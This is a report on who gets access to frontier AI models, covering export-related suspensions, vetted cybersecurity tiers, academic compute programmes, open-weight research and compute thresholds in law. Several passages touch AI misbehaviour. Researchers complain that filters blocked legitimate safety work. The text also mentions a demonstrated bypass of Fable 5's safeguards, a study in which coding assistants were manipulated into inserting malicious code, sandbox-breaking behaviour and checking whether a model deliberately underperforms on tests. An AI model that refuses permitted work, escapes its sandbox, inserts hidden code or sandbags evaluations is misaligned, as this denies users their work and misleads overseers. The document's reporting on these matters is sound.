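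The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the government may have known more than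 it told the company.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. American Companies' *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic Claude* reports that access was cut off for 18 days, and that until 7 July subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. This limit looks like a way of coping with limited capacity. RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic would also now send some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

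### Astra and OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI was already vetting security researchers before giving them a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August it split its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* identifies as Blue and Red. Blue is for defenders, and Red is for people who test systems by attacking them. The higher tier came with a more capable hacking model, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026).

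When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, vetted Daybreak firms got it first. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that paying ChatGPT users had to wait and that Altman apologised to them. OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. More chips would have let OpenAI reopen the $200 subscriptions it paused that month, but subscribers still would not have had the full hacking capabilities.

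In November OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Loosening Astra's safeguards would therefore not put other users on equal terms with those customers. Some security researchers complained that the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

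OpenAI also searches some software for flaws itself. It spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and prepared patches for 948 possible flaws, at about $1,270 each. Volunteers who maintain such software can benefit without access to the model, but OpenAI decides which software to search.

### How outsiders apply

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since 6 October, when it began to include Mythos. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic explains that its models on general sale block most hacking-related work, including work that defenders need. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest tier.

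| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

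According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals must show a government photo ID and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. A security company that wants Red Team Access must also run background checks, use only devices it controls, and prove its expertise. Either credit for a recently catalogued software flaw or a recognised accreditation is enough proof. A small company with neither must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

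A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It runs a separate programme for the life sciences.

Some customers can use Mythos without passing these checks. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use it to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than direct access. The arrangement works well for a hospital that wants safer software, but researchers can't learn much about the model from the scan results.

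### Why insiders have better models

Safety researchers outside the companies also want these models as research assistants. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists five reasons, in the author's order of seriousness, why a developer's employees may have better models than outsiders do. The developer may never release its best models, may release them late, may add safeguards that don't bind its own staff, may charge too much or limit use, or may withhold methods such as fine-tuning.

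The post dates from late June, when Fable 5 was offline and the public could not buy any model of that class. It correctly predicted that such models would go on sale within weeks. In a comment, the author gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance that this would be the last widely sold generation. Astra and newer versions of Fable have since gone on general sale, though with restrictions on hacking.

Outsiders had to wait nine weeks from the start of Project Glasswing until the release of Fable 5, and twelve until they had it back after the suspension. The author expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. If *uplift* is the number of times faster that AI makes research, the insiders' advantage at time T is

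uplift(T) ÷ uplift(T − delay).

The figures come from a forecasting model by AI Futures. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders using three-month-old models about twice as fast, a ratio of 1.4. By February 2029, the speedups would be 84 for insiders and 9 for outsiders, a ratio of about 9. By May, they would be 1,700 and 84, a ratio of about 20. These forecasts for software research are speculative, and the author thinks they overstate the gap because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less. The argument depends only on progress accelerating.

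The author expected safeguards to matter little because they had seen no safety researchers complain of blocked work. Several researchers then complained in the comments. One said that safeguards against hacking, including those on Opus 4.8, had been a huge problem for work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. A strategy researcher at the non-profit Forethought had been blocked fairly often in about five days of using Fable, mostly while reviewing documents. Apollo had no access to a version without the strict filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote that METR would be much less able to measure how well AI does such research if it always had to work under Fable's safeguards.

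Anthropic told Fortune that at least 95 per cent of Fable sessions ran without rerouting. That figure is compatible with the complaints, because if 4 per cent of sessions concerned the restricted subjects, the filters could interrupt all of them and the claim would still be true. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests and 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Neither figure covers AI research, and neither do Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

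The gap between insiders and outsiders may now depend more on safeguards than on which model they use. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 per cent. A security team using Opus 5.5 without safeguards would find about 150 fewer flaws than one using Mythos, but a team whose requests the safeguards block might get no help. The test may understate Mythos's advantage in finding unknown flaws. Mozilla said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its bug-finding results compared with 5.1.

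The author thinks being unable to fine-tune won't matter much to outsiders, because they can benefit from a model that the developer has already tuned for its own research. A commenter agreed with much of the post but pointed out that people who study models need fine-tuning and access to internals much more than people who use them. Anthropic promises neither in any of its three tiers, which differ in the security work they allow. The commenter also expects access to get easier, because developers will want systems that stay safe even if one of their own employees turns hostile, and the same protections would work for outsiders.

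Commenters disagreed over whether METR should reveal any special access it has. One argued that secrecy makes METR less attractive to thieves and spares developers many similar requests. Another replied that developers can easily refuse such requests, and that evaluators shouldn't bar themselves from complaining when they lack the access they need. The second view seems stronger for evaluators, because the public relies on them to say how thorough a test was.

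### Whether philanthropy could pay

The post's author is optimistic that philanthropists could pay for most of the use, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, if developers sold outsiders their best internal models without a markup. Funders worried about rising prices could invest in compute, or in assets whose value rises with it, so that their money would grow as prices rose.

Token prices have fallen so far. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview. The student's $2,000 would now buy 250 million input tokens. Chip rents rose over the same year, but a fund that owned chips or had prepaid for them would have been protected from the increase. Shares in chip companies would be a less reliable hedge, because share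 prices also depend on many other things.

Money would not have bought access to Mythos Preview in April or to Fable 5 during the suspension. The plan depends on developers agreeing to sell, so the author would seek access first and subsidies later. That order makes sense because outsiders who already have the model can show a funder or a government what they could achieve with more tokens.

### Rules for sharing access

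Each way of choosing users favours different people.

| Rule | Who gains | Who loses | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Large companies, well-funded charities | Students, small charities | Fable on general sale |
| Queue | People who apply early and can wait | Latecomers, anyone with a deadline | Reviews for Red Team Access |
| Expected public benefit | Maintainers of widely used software | Small organisations, researchers whose benefits are hard to measure | Project Glasswing |
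| Security clearance | Established firms with certificates | New firms, people without formal credentials | Both companies' verification programmes |
| Government priority | Agencies and the companies they favour | Foreign users, other customers | The White House objection, the June suspension |

Allocating access by price is quick and needs no committee, and price can also ration speed. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. If an evaluator's attempts each take four days, and nearly all of that time goes to producing tokens, fast mode could cut each attempt to about 1.6 days. But price is a poor way to decide who gets a dangerous capability, because a criminal who expects to make a million dollars can outbid a hospital.

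Expected benefit was a sensible basis for deciding who got access to Mythos Preview, though Anthropic's estimate measures the harm an attack would cause, not how much access would reduce that harm. A company like Google has many security experts and might gain less from the model than a hospital software supplier that has two. But if fixing flaws is the bottleneck, access helps an organisation more when it has enough staff to fix what the model finds.

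This rule also allows for lobbying. Axios reported that organisations spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, also offered the model through their own cloud services, though they would probably have qualified anyway because they maintain so much software. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and the names of the organisations it chose, though it might take longer to decide.

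Setting aside a small share for independent testing would have been cheap under any of these rules. AISI's full suite of hacking tests uses at most 26.75 billion tokens, which would cost about $670,000 at Mythos Preview's input price. That is less than 1 per cent of the credits Anthropic promised to its partners.

Clearance is easier to check than a private judgement about public benefit, because applicants can read the requirements in advance. But for the highest tier, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and publishes no target time for a decision. A German company that tests power grids could meet every published requirement and still have to wait for a review involving a foreign government.

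## University researchers: public computing time, free credits and open models

Most academics who study AI work with whatever chips and money their university can provide. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. DeepSeek v3 takes about eight H200 GPUs to run, so a typical respondent couldn't have run it. The paper also reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from a university.

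It is less clear how much this holds academic research back. Several studies have tried to measure it, and at first sight they disagree.

### Two studies from before ChatGPT

The two best-known studies came out in 2024 but mostly describe the field before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they are now history.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* uses a database of 650 notable models to identify the quarter that used the most training compute in each period. Academic labs built around 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working without academic partners built about 81 per cent. Universities working on their own built one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year.

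These figures show who built large models, but a university can also examine a model it didn't build. However, the study also found that companies share less of what outside researchers need to do this. Among 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 81 per cent of the all-academic teams published their code. The study used a statistical model to estimate a rate of about 49 per cent for all-industry teams. The sample is small and ends in 2021, but one would expect companies with products to protect to share less.

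Academics may also find it easier to publish unfavorable findings, because tenured professors are less likely to lose their jobs for it. The study cites a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, after which a co-author who worked at Google reportedly lost their job.

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work. They ran the survey mainly in June 2022, among people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences or who worked on AI in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and two-thirds of those who finished worked in universities.

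The researchers surveyed rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first.

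In a survey by Gelles and colleagues, academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. Their computing power may still have differed, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. The response rate was also low. Gelles and colleagues had contact details for about 31,000 people, so if they wrote to all of them, fewer than one in fifty answered.

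The researchers who used the most compute worried about it, and the academics among them worried most. Gelles and colleagues warn that giving out more chips could widen the gap between researchers, because those who already use a lot of compute are the most likely to apply.

### Chips, acceptance and citations

More recent studies have counted the chips reported in published papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,828 papers accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 5,889 were about foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The study also includes a survey of 229 first authors.

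Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations. The link was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for their total speed. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the same number as in the survey Allen and Taufer cite. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters.

The evidence on acceptance is much weaker. Hao and colleagues write that greater access to GPUs goes with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but only ICLR publishes the papers it rejects. Rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, though the researchers call the two distributions "very similar".

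Even the link with citations is only a correlation. Suppose one lab has 64 chips, a famous professor, two full-time engineers and former students at Google, and another lab has four chips and none of the rest. If the first lab's papers get twice as many citations, the chips might explain all of the difference or none of it. A lab with well-known papers can also win grants for chips more easily, so the citations may come first. If a public programme had more qualified applicants than it had chips for and chose among them by lottery, researchers could get better evidence by comparing what winners and losers went on to publish.

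The chip counts are unreliable. Only about 17 per cent of the papers gave the number of GPUs. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers, 46 per cent of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15 per cent had used fewer. Some of the unreported GPUs had run experiments that did not appear in the paper.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, compared papers from the same year, on the same topic and at the same venue to try to rule out some other explanations for the link between computing power and citations. Their sample was 13,921 papers from three conferences on language technology. A tenfold increase in reported computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. A paper that used forty chips instead of four might therefore move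 from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and the 54th. Computing power explained less than an additional half a per cent of the variation in citations.

Computing power was also far more concentrated than citations. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the reported total but only 27 to 32 per cent of citations. Their share of citations would have been about 20 per cent if computing power and citations were unrelated, so the advantage is real but small. Chen and colleagues could compare only papers that reported their hardware, and just 38.5 per cent gave both the type and the number of GPUs.

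### How the findings fit together

A university can lose the ability to build frontier models while most of its AI researchers continue work that needs four chips. Researchers choose projects to fit their equipment. One told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who does this won't report abandoning a project for lack of compute. The avoided project also never becomes a paper, so counts of the chips used in papers or the citations they receive leave it out.

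For that reason, the survey and the citation studies probably understate how much compute determines what academics work on. Comparing papers on the same topic adds to the understatement, because it misses researchers who switch topics for lack of chips. Chen and colleagues found that papers on AI agents used much more computing power than papers on syntax, so a chip shortage could push a researcher from agents to syntax.

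In Hao and colleagues' data, foundation models were the subject of 2 per cent of accepted papers in 2022 and 35 per cent in 2024, so the 2022 survey probably reached far fewer researchers who needed large models than a survey would today. Anyone who now wants to examine a frontier-sized model counts as a heavy user, and the heavy users were already worried in 2022.

### The National AI Research Resource

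Governments have tried to close the gap by sharing computers. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors take part. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on a commercial site about grants, describes the pilot as a mix of federal supercomputers, cloud credits from companies, datasets and trained models.

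Researchers apply for an *allocation*, a set amount of time or credit on one of these systems. Granted describes a monthly cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions, so applicants don't have to win a research grant as part of the process. Allen and Taufer explain that ACCESS, NSF's older programme for sharing supercomputers, quickly approves small requests for a first project and sends large ones to competitive review. NAIRR also has small starter allocations. A Cornell team used one to build KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI models can tie and untie knots.

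After two years, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026, the total was over 800 research projects, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900, but that figure includes educators as well as research teams.

Many of these teams use AI as a research tool. One is training a model to identify agricultural pests, and another is planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Others study the models themselves. Using NAIRR, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. NSF chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they don't show how much of the computing time goes to each kind of work.

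On 1 September 2026 NSF began making the pilot permanent by choosing the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF had offered a single award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and San Diego received the full amount. The award pays for a website where researchers can find and request resources, and for coordination, training and user support. FedScoop reports that the money comes from NSF's normal budget.

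Spending on support instead of chips makes some sense because many of Gelles and colleagues' respondents were short of skilled people. A scientist who wins time on an unfamiliar system may need weeks to get her software running. In 2024 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a separate grant to help pilot users set up their work on Nvidia's cloud (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*).

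### How much computing the public supply can offer

The $35 million award comes to $7 million a year over five years. If NSF had spent that on chips instead, it could have rented about 340 H100s at the March 2026 contract rate. OpenAI planned to spend $35 million on compute every six hours in 2026.

NAIRR's total capacity is hard to work out because so many agencies and companies contribute to it, but one purchase gives an idea of the scale. Bruch (2024), in *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities*, reports that the pilot paid for 34 new servers at San Diego with four H100s each:

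34 × 4 = 136 H100s.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million chips, nearly 13,000 times as many as the 136 considered here. If 900 teams split a year on the 136 chips equally, each team would get one chip for 55 days. Their real share is larger because they can also use other machines.

A public resource of 136 chips is too small to build a rival to GPT-6 Astra, but it can support a good deal of testing. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes ten thousand H100s about seventeen days, would take these 136 chips about three and a half years. But they could do all 80 training runs in one evaluation on The Well, the benchmark of scientific simulations, at the same time and finish in 12 hours.

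A much larger NAIRR has been under discussion for years. Gelles and colleagues mention proposals for one costing $2.25 billion, or about 16 days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. That would still pay for many academic projects, most of which need a few chips for a few months.

Shared computers also tend to serve the universities that already have the most resources. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of NSF's national systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also have more researchers, so the figures don't prove that the rules favour them. But these universities have staff who help with applications, while a lecturer at a small college may have to write her application between classes. The award that funds ACCESS ends in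 2027, and NSF is still working out how the permanent NAIRR will operate.

Donated cloud credits are also uncertain, because a company may give fewer when customers are waiting for its servers than when it has spare capacity.

Britain set up its own AI Research Resource for similar reasons. According to Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, the application deadline for at least one route into it, a cloud pilot at the Hartree Centre, had passed by 19 September 2026. Someone with a new idea that autumn would have had to find another route or wait for another call, whereas an American could apply in NAIRR's next monthly round. In China, by contrast, government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence received enough money and compute to train large models themselves, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Concentrating resources this way can produce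 a large model, but it leaves less for hundreds of small teams.

### Free seats and credits

Many academics need access to a commercial model more than they need chips. Developers offer this access mainly through seats and credits. A *seat* is a subscription for one person, who normally uses the model through the company's app. *Credits* pay for API requests, so a researcher's program can send thousands of test questions and record every answer. This makes credits much more useful for studying a model systematically, though a seat may be enough for a chemist who wants help reading papers.

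Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, examined the public terms of ten programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. Six come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other four from public bodies or universities, some of which pass on credits from companies.

| Programme | What recipients get | Stated duration | Measures use or results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 1 year | No |
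| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | Not stated | Yes* |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | Not stated | No |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 1 year | No |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed access | 1 year, or about 6 months for high-risk work | No |
| NAIRR pilot | Computing time | Not stated | No |
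| University of Toronto Claude credits | Credits | 1 year | Yes |
| Connecticut AI Alliance | Credits | Not stated | Yes |
| Stanford Google Cloud grants | Credits | Not stated | No |

*General figures on the use of ChatGPT in science, not on this programme's recipients.

Six programmes don't state how long access lasts, so a doctoral student planning a two-year study could lose the model halfway through. Seven report no measure of use or results. Some of those seven publish how many awards they have made, but that doesn't show whether the awards were used or led to discoveries. For example, Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific groups, but outsiders can't tell from that number how many scientists will use them.

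Free credits can pay for serious testing. Anthropic offers up to $30,000 in credits for a scientific project, enough to run AISI's full suite of hacking tests about five times at the average cost per run. But a programme meant for biology or chemistry won't necessarily fund someone who wants to attack the model. Five of the ten programmes accept only certain kinds of institution, which excludes some independent researchers.

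Credits also come with the usual limits of API access. These limits hardly matter for a study of how people use a chatbot, but they may rule out the most useful methods for studying why it lies.

### When the university has to agree too

A researcher who wins an award may still be unable to use it because of her university's rules on software, contracts, student participation and data. Lavinda uses the term *authorization gap* for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it for the intended research.

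She followed one case, her own. A provider had awarded her a workspace with 25 seats. Her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether her students could use the workspace under supervision with published literature and public data, and what approval she needed. The system created a ticket automatically, but eighteen days later she had received no decision, no request for documents and no name of anyone responsible. She adds that the university still hadn't replied when she published the paper.

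Eighteen days isn't long for a university to review a contract, but it is 5 per cent of a one-year award if the year has already started. It is more worrying that she couldn't know whether the answer would take another week or another year. Meanwhile, the provider could count 25 seats as awarded. She lacked her employer's permission, so more chips or a more generous developer would not have helped her.

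The study has several limits. Its sole author holds access through one of the ten programmes and took part in the only case she traced. The date of her request comes from her own account, because the screenshots she kept don't show it. One case can show that such a delay happens, but not how often. The ten programmes are mostly American, and a provider may offer better terms in private than it publishes.

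Lavinda used an AI model to help classify the programmes' terms in two separate passes. The passes agreed on how long access lasts and which programmes exclude certain institutions. They agreed much less on whether recipients could start work without further approval from their institutions. Agreement on this question scored only 0.275, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One pass found that eight of the ten programmes didn't make this clear, and the other found nine. Both counts include unclear cases, so they don't mean that eight or nine programmes lead to a delay.

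To the paper's credit, Lavinda reports a result she didn't expect. She had thought the application rules would contain many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, but both passes found just three across all ten programmes. The rules usually made clear who could apply, and the gaps concerned what happened afterwards.

She proposes several low-cost remedies. Programmes could publish how many recipients start using their award, how long that takes, and how many are still using it after 90 days. Universities could name the person who decides, list the documents they require and give an expected response time. The University of Maryland already publishes instructions for getting Claude by several routes, including some that it does not support centrally.

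### What open-weight models allow

Academics can avoid many of these problems by studying a model they can download. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they examined, ahead of closed models such as GPT.

An open model can quickly create a field of study. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* counted 20 papers at NeurIPS in 2019 that studied BERT or its close relatives, and 65 in 2021. Researchers examined what it had learned, how its parts worked and where it failed. Most of them could not have afforded to train such a model from scratch.

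A researcher who has a model's parameters on her own machine can read the numbers inside the model as it answers a question. She can change some of them and see whether the answer changes, which tells her more than watching the output. She can also repeat the experiment on the same model next year, and another university can check her result. Repeats cost little if she already has the chips. Running four H100s around the clock for two weeks costs about $130 in electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the doctoral student with $2,000 could run her tasks eight times without asking anyone for credits.

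Memory sets a limit on what she can study this way. A model stored at two bytes per parameter needs

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

for its parameters alone. Four H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold that, with some room for the text it is working on. Fine-tuning every parameter takes far more, because the computer also has to store gradients and other running totals. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for the same model, which would fill twenty H100s. Cheaper methods adjust only a small number of added parameters, but they may not show everything that a well-funded attacker could make the model do.

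The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University, is meant to help researchers study the largest open models. They can examine a model's internal computations on a shared supercomputer in Illinois, with resources from NAIRR, so universities don't each have to buy their own machines. A shared service can serve many more people than the same chips divided among their offices, because others can use the chips while one researcher thinks about a result.

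Open models usually come from companies, which benefit from releasing them because outsiders find bugs for free and future employees learn to use the company's tools. A company can stop releasing models when those benefits no longer seem worth it. Its choice of what to release also influences what academics study.

### What they can't show about closed models

A result from an open model can show that something is possible. If a team makes one open coding model insert malicious code, developers of closed models have good reason to check their own. The result doesn't show how often closed models would do the same, because they were trained differently and their developers may have fixed the problem or made it worse.

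Customers of a closed model also use the systems built around it. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, passed risky requests to a weaker model before answering. Researchers who study only open-weight models do not learn whether such a filter works, how often it blocks harmless research or how easily an attacker can get past it.

Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed ones. The lag is usually a matter of months, though it varies by task, and an open model that does well on a familiar benchmark may be further behind on long, unfamiliar work. A few months can matter a great deal. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubled every 4.7 months under its smaller token budget. If open models followed the same path with a delay, the best closed model could handle tasks longer by a factor of

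2^(delay in months ÷ 4.7).

That comes to about 1.6 for a delay of three months, 2.4 for six months and nearly 6 for a year. A university that tests only open models would therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability after customers of a closed model already had it. The discovery would come too late to serve as a warning, but it can still help people who have to defend against the open version.

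Methods developed on open models carry over to other models better than results do. Academics can use open models to improve tools for examining a model's internals without a developer's consent. But to find out whether GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforms on tests, researchers have to use those tools on Astra itself, and a university group would need an invitation like the one OpenAI gave Goodfire.

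## Compute thresholds in law, and the regulators' own means of testing

Several governments have written laws about frontier models instead of waiting for an invitation to study them. These laws mostly define which models and developers they cover by using a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have one.

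### Why regulators count compute

Nobody knows how dangerous a model is before testing it, which makes it hard to write a law that targets dangerous models directly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to regulate. Training a large model often takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone chips, but it is much harder to stop people from getting data, algorithms or trained models. Regulators can express compute as a number and check it. And a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, so governments have few firms to deal with.

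*Compute governance* means using compute to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. A rule that developers must report large training runs lets a government observe what they are building. The National AI Research Resource allocates compute to academics. Export controls restrict compute, as when the United States bars the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China. The thresholds in this section mostly help governments observe. A developer that passes one can keep training but must assess the model's risks and report on them.

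### What 10²⁵ operations cost

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that after about 17 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, about 40 per cent of its peak speed, the run takes

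10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

At the March 2026 contract rate of $2.35 an hour, a final training run at the threshold costs about $16 million. The cost depends heavily on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. With the 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million. These figures cover only the final run. If final runs make up a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer at the threshold might have spent over $100 million on research.

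Ten thousand H100s would finish a training run at the European threshold in about 29 days, drawing little more than half the power of an average American hyperscale data centre. The run would be much less conspicuous than the giant sites in Memphis and Abilene, and an inspector couldn't tell it from a video service from the electricity bill alone. All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could in theory have done the same work in four hours. A regulator therefore depends on the developer to report its compute, and needs access to the developer's records to check the figure.

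The Act counts the compute used for the main training run, for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

### Duties above the European line

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties. It must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a provider whose model carries systemic risk must also:

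- evaluate the model, including with organised attempts to make it misbehave
- assess the risks and reduce them
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

An open licence doesn't exempt a provider from this second list. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have a transition period.

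Testing a model costs much less than the training run that triggers the tests. AISI's full suite of hacking tests costs at most $32,100, or 0.2 per cent of a $16 million training run. Staff and other kinds of tests add to that, but a developer with enough money to train a model past the threshold can also afford the tokens to test it.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the source of the 20 business days for outside testing. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

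### Three American states at ten times the level

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure. On the assumptions above, a run of that size takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $163 million. GPT-4o, which took perhaps 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

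| Law | Threshold | Revenue test for the heavier duties | In force | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
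| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | January 2027 | From January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the legislature's first version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. At $163 million for 10²⁶ operations, the cost test would have excluded hardly any developers in 2026. Once computing got about 40 per cent cheaper, it would have increasingly excluded models just above the compute threshold. The final version drops the cost test and matches California's test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent.

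In California, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. OpenAI's revenue is about forty times that threshold. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars but sold nothing is exempt from the additional duties, however capable its model is.

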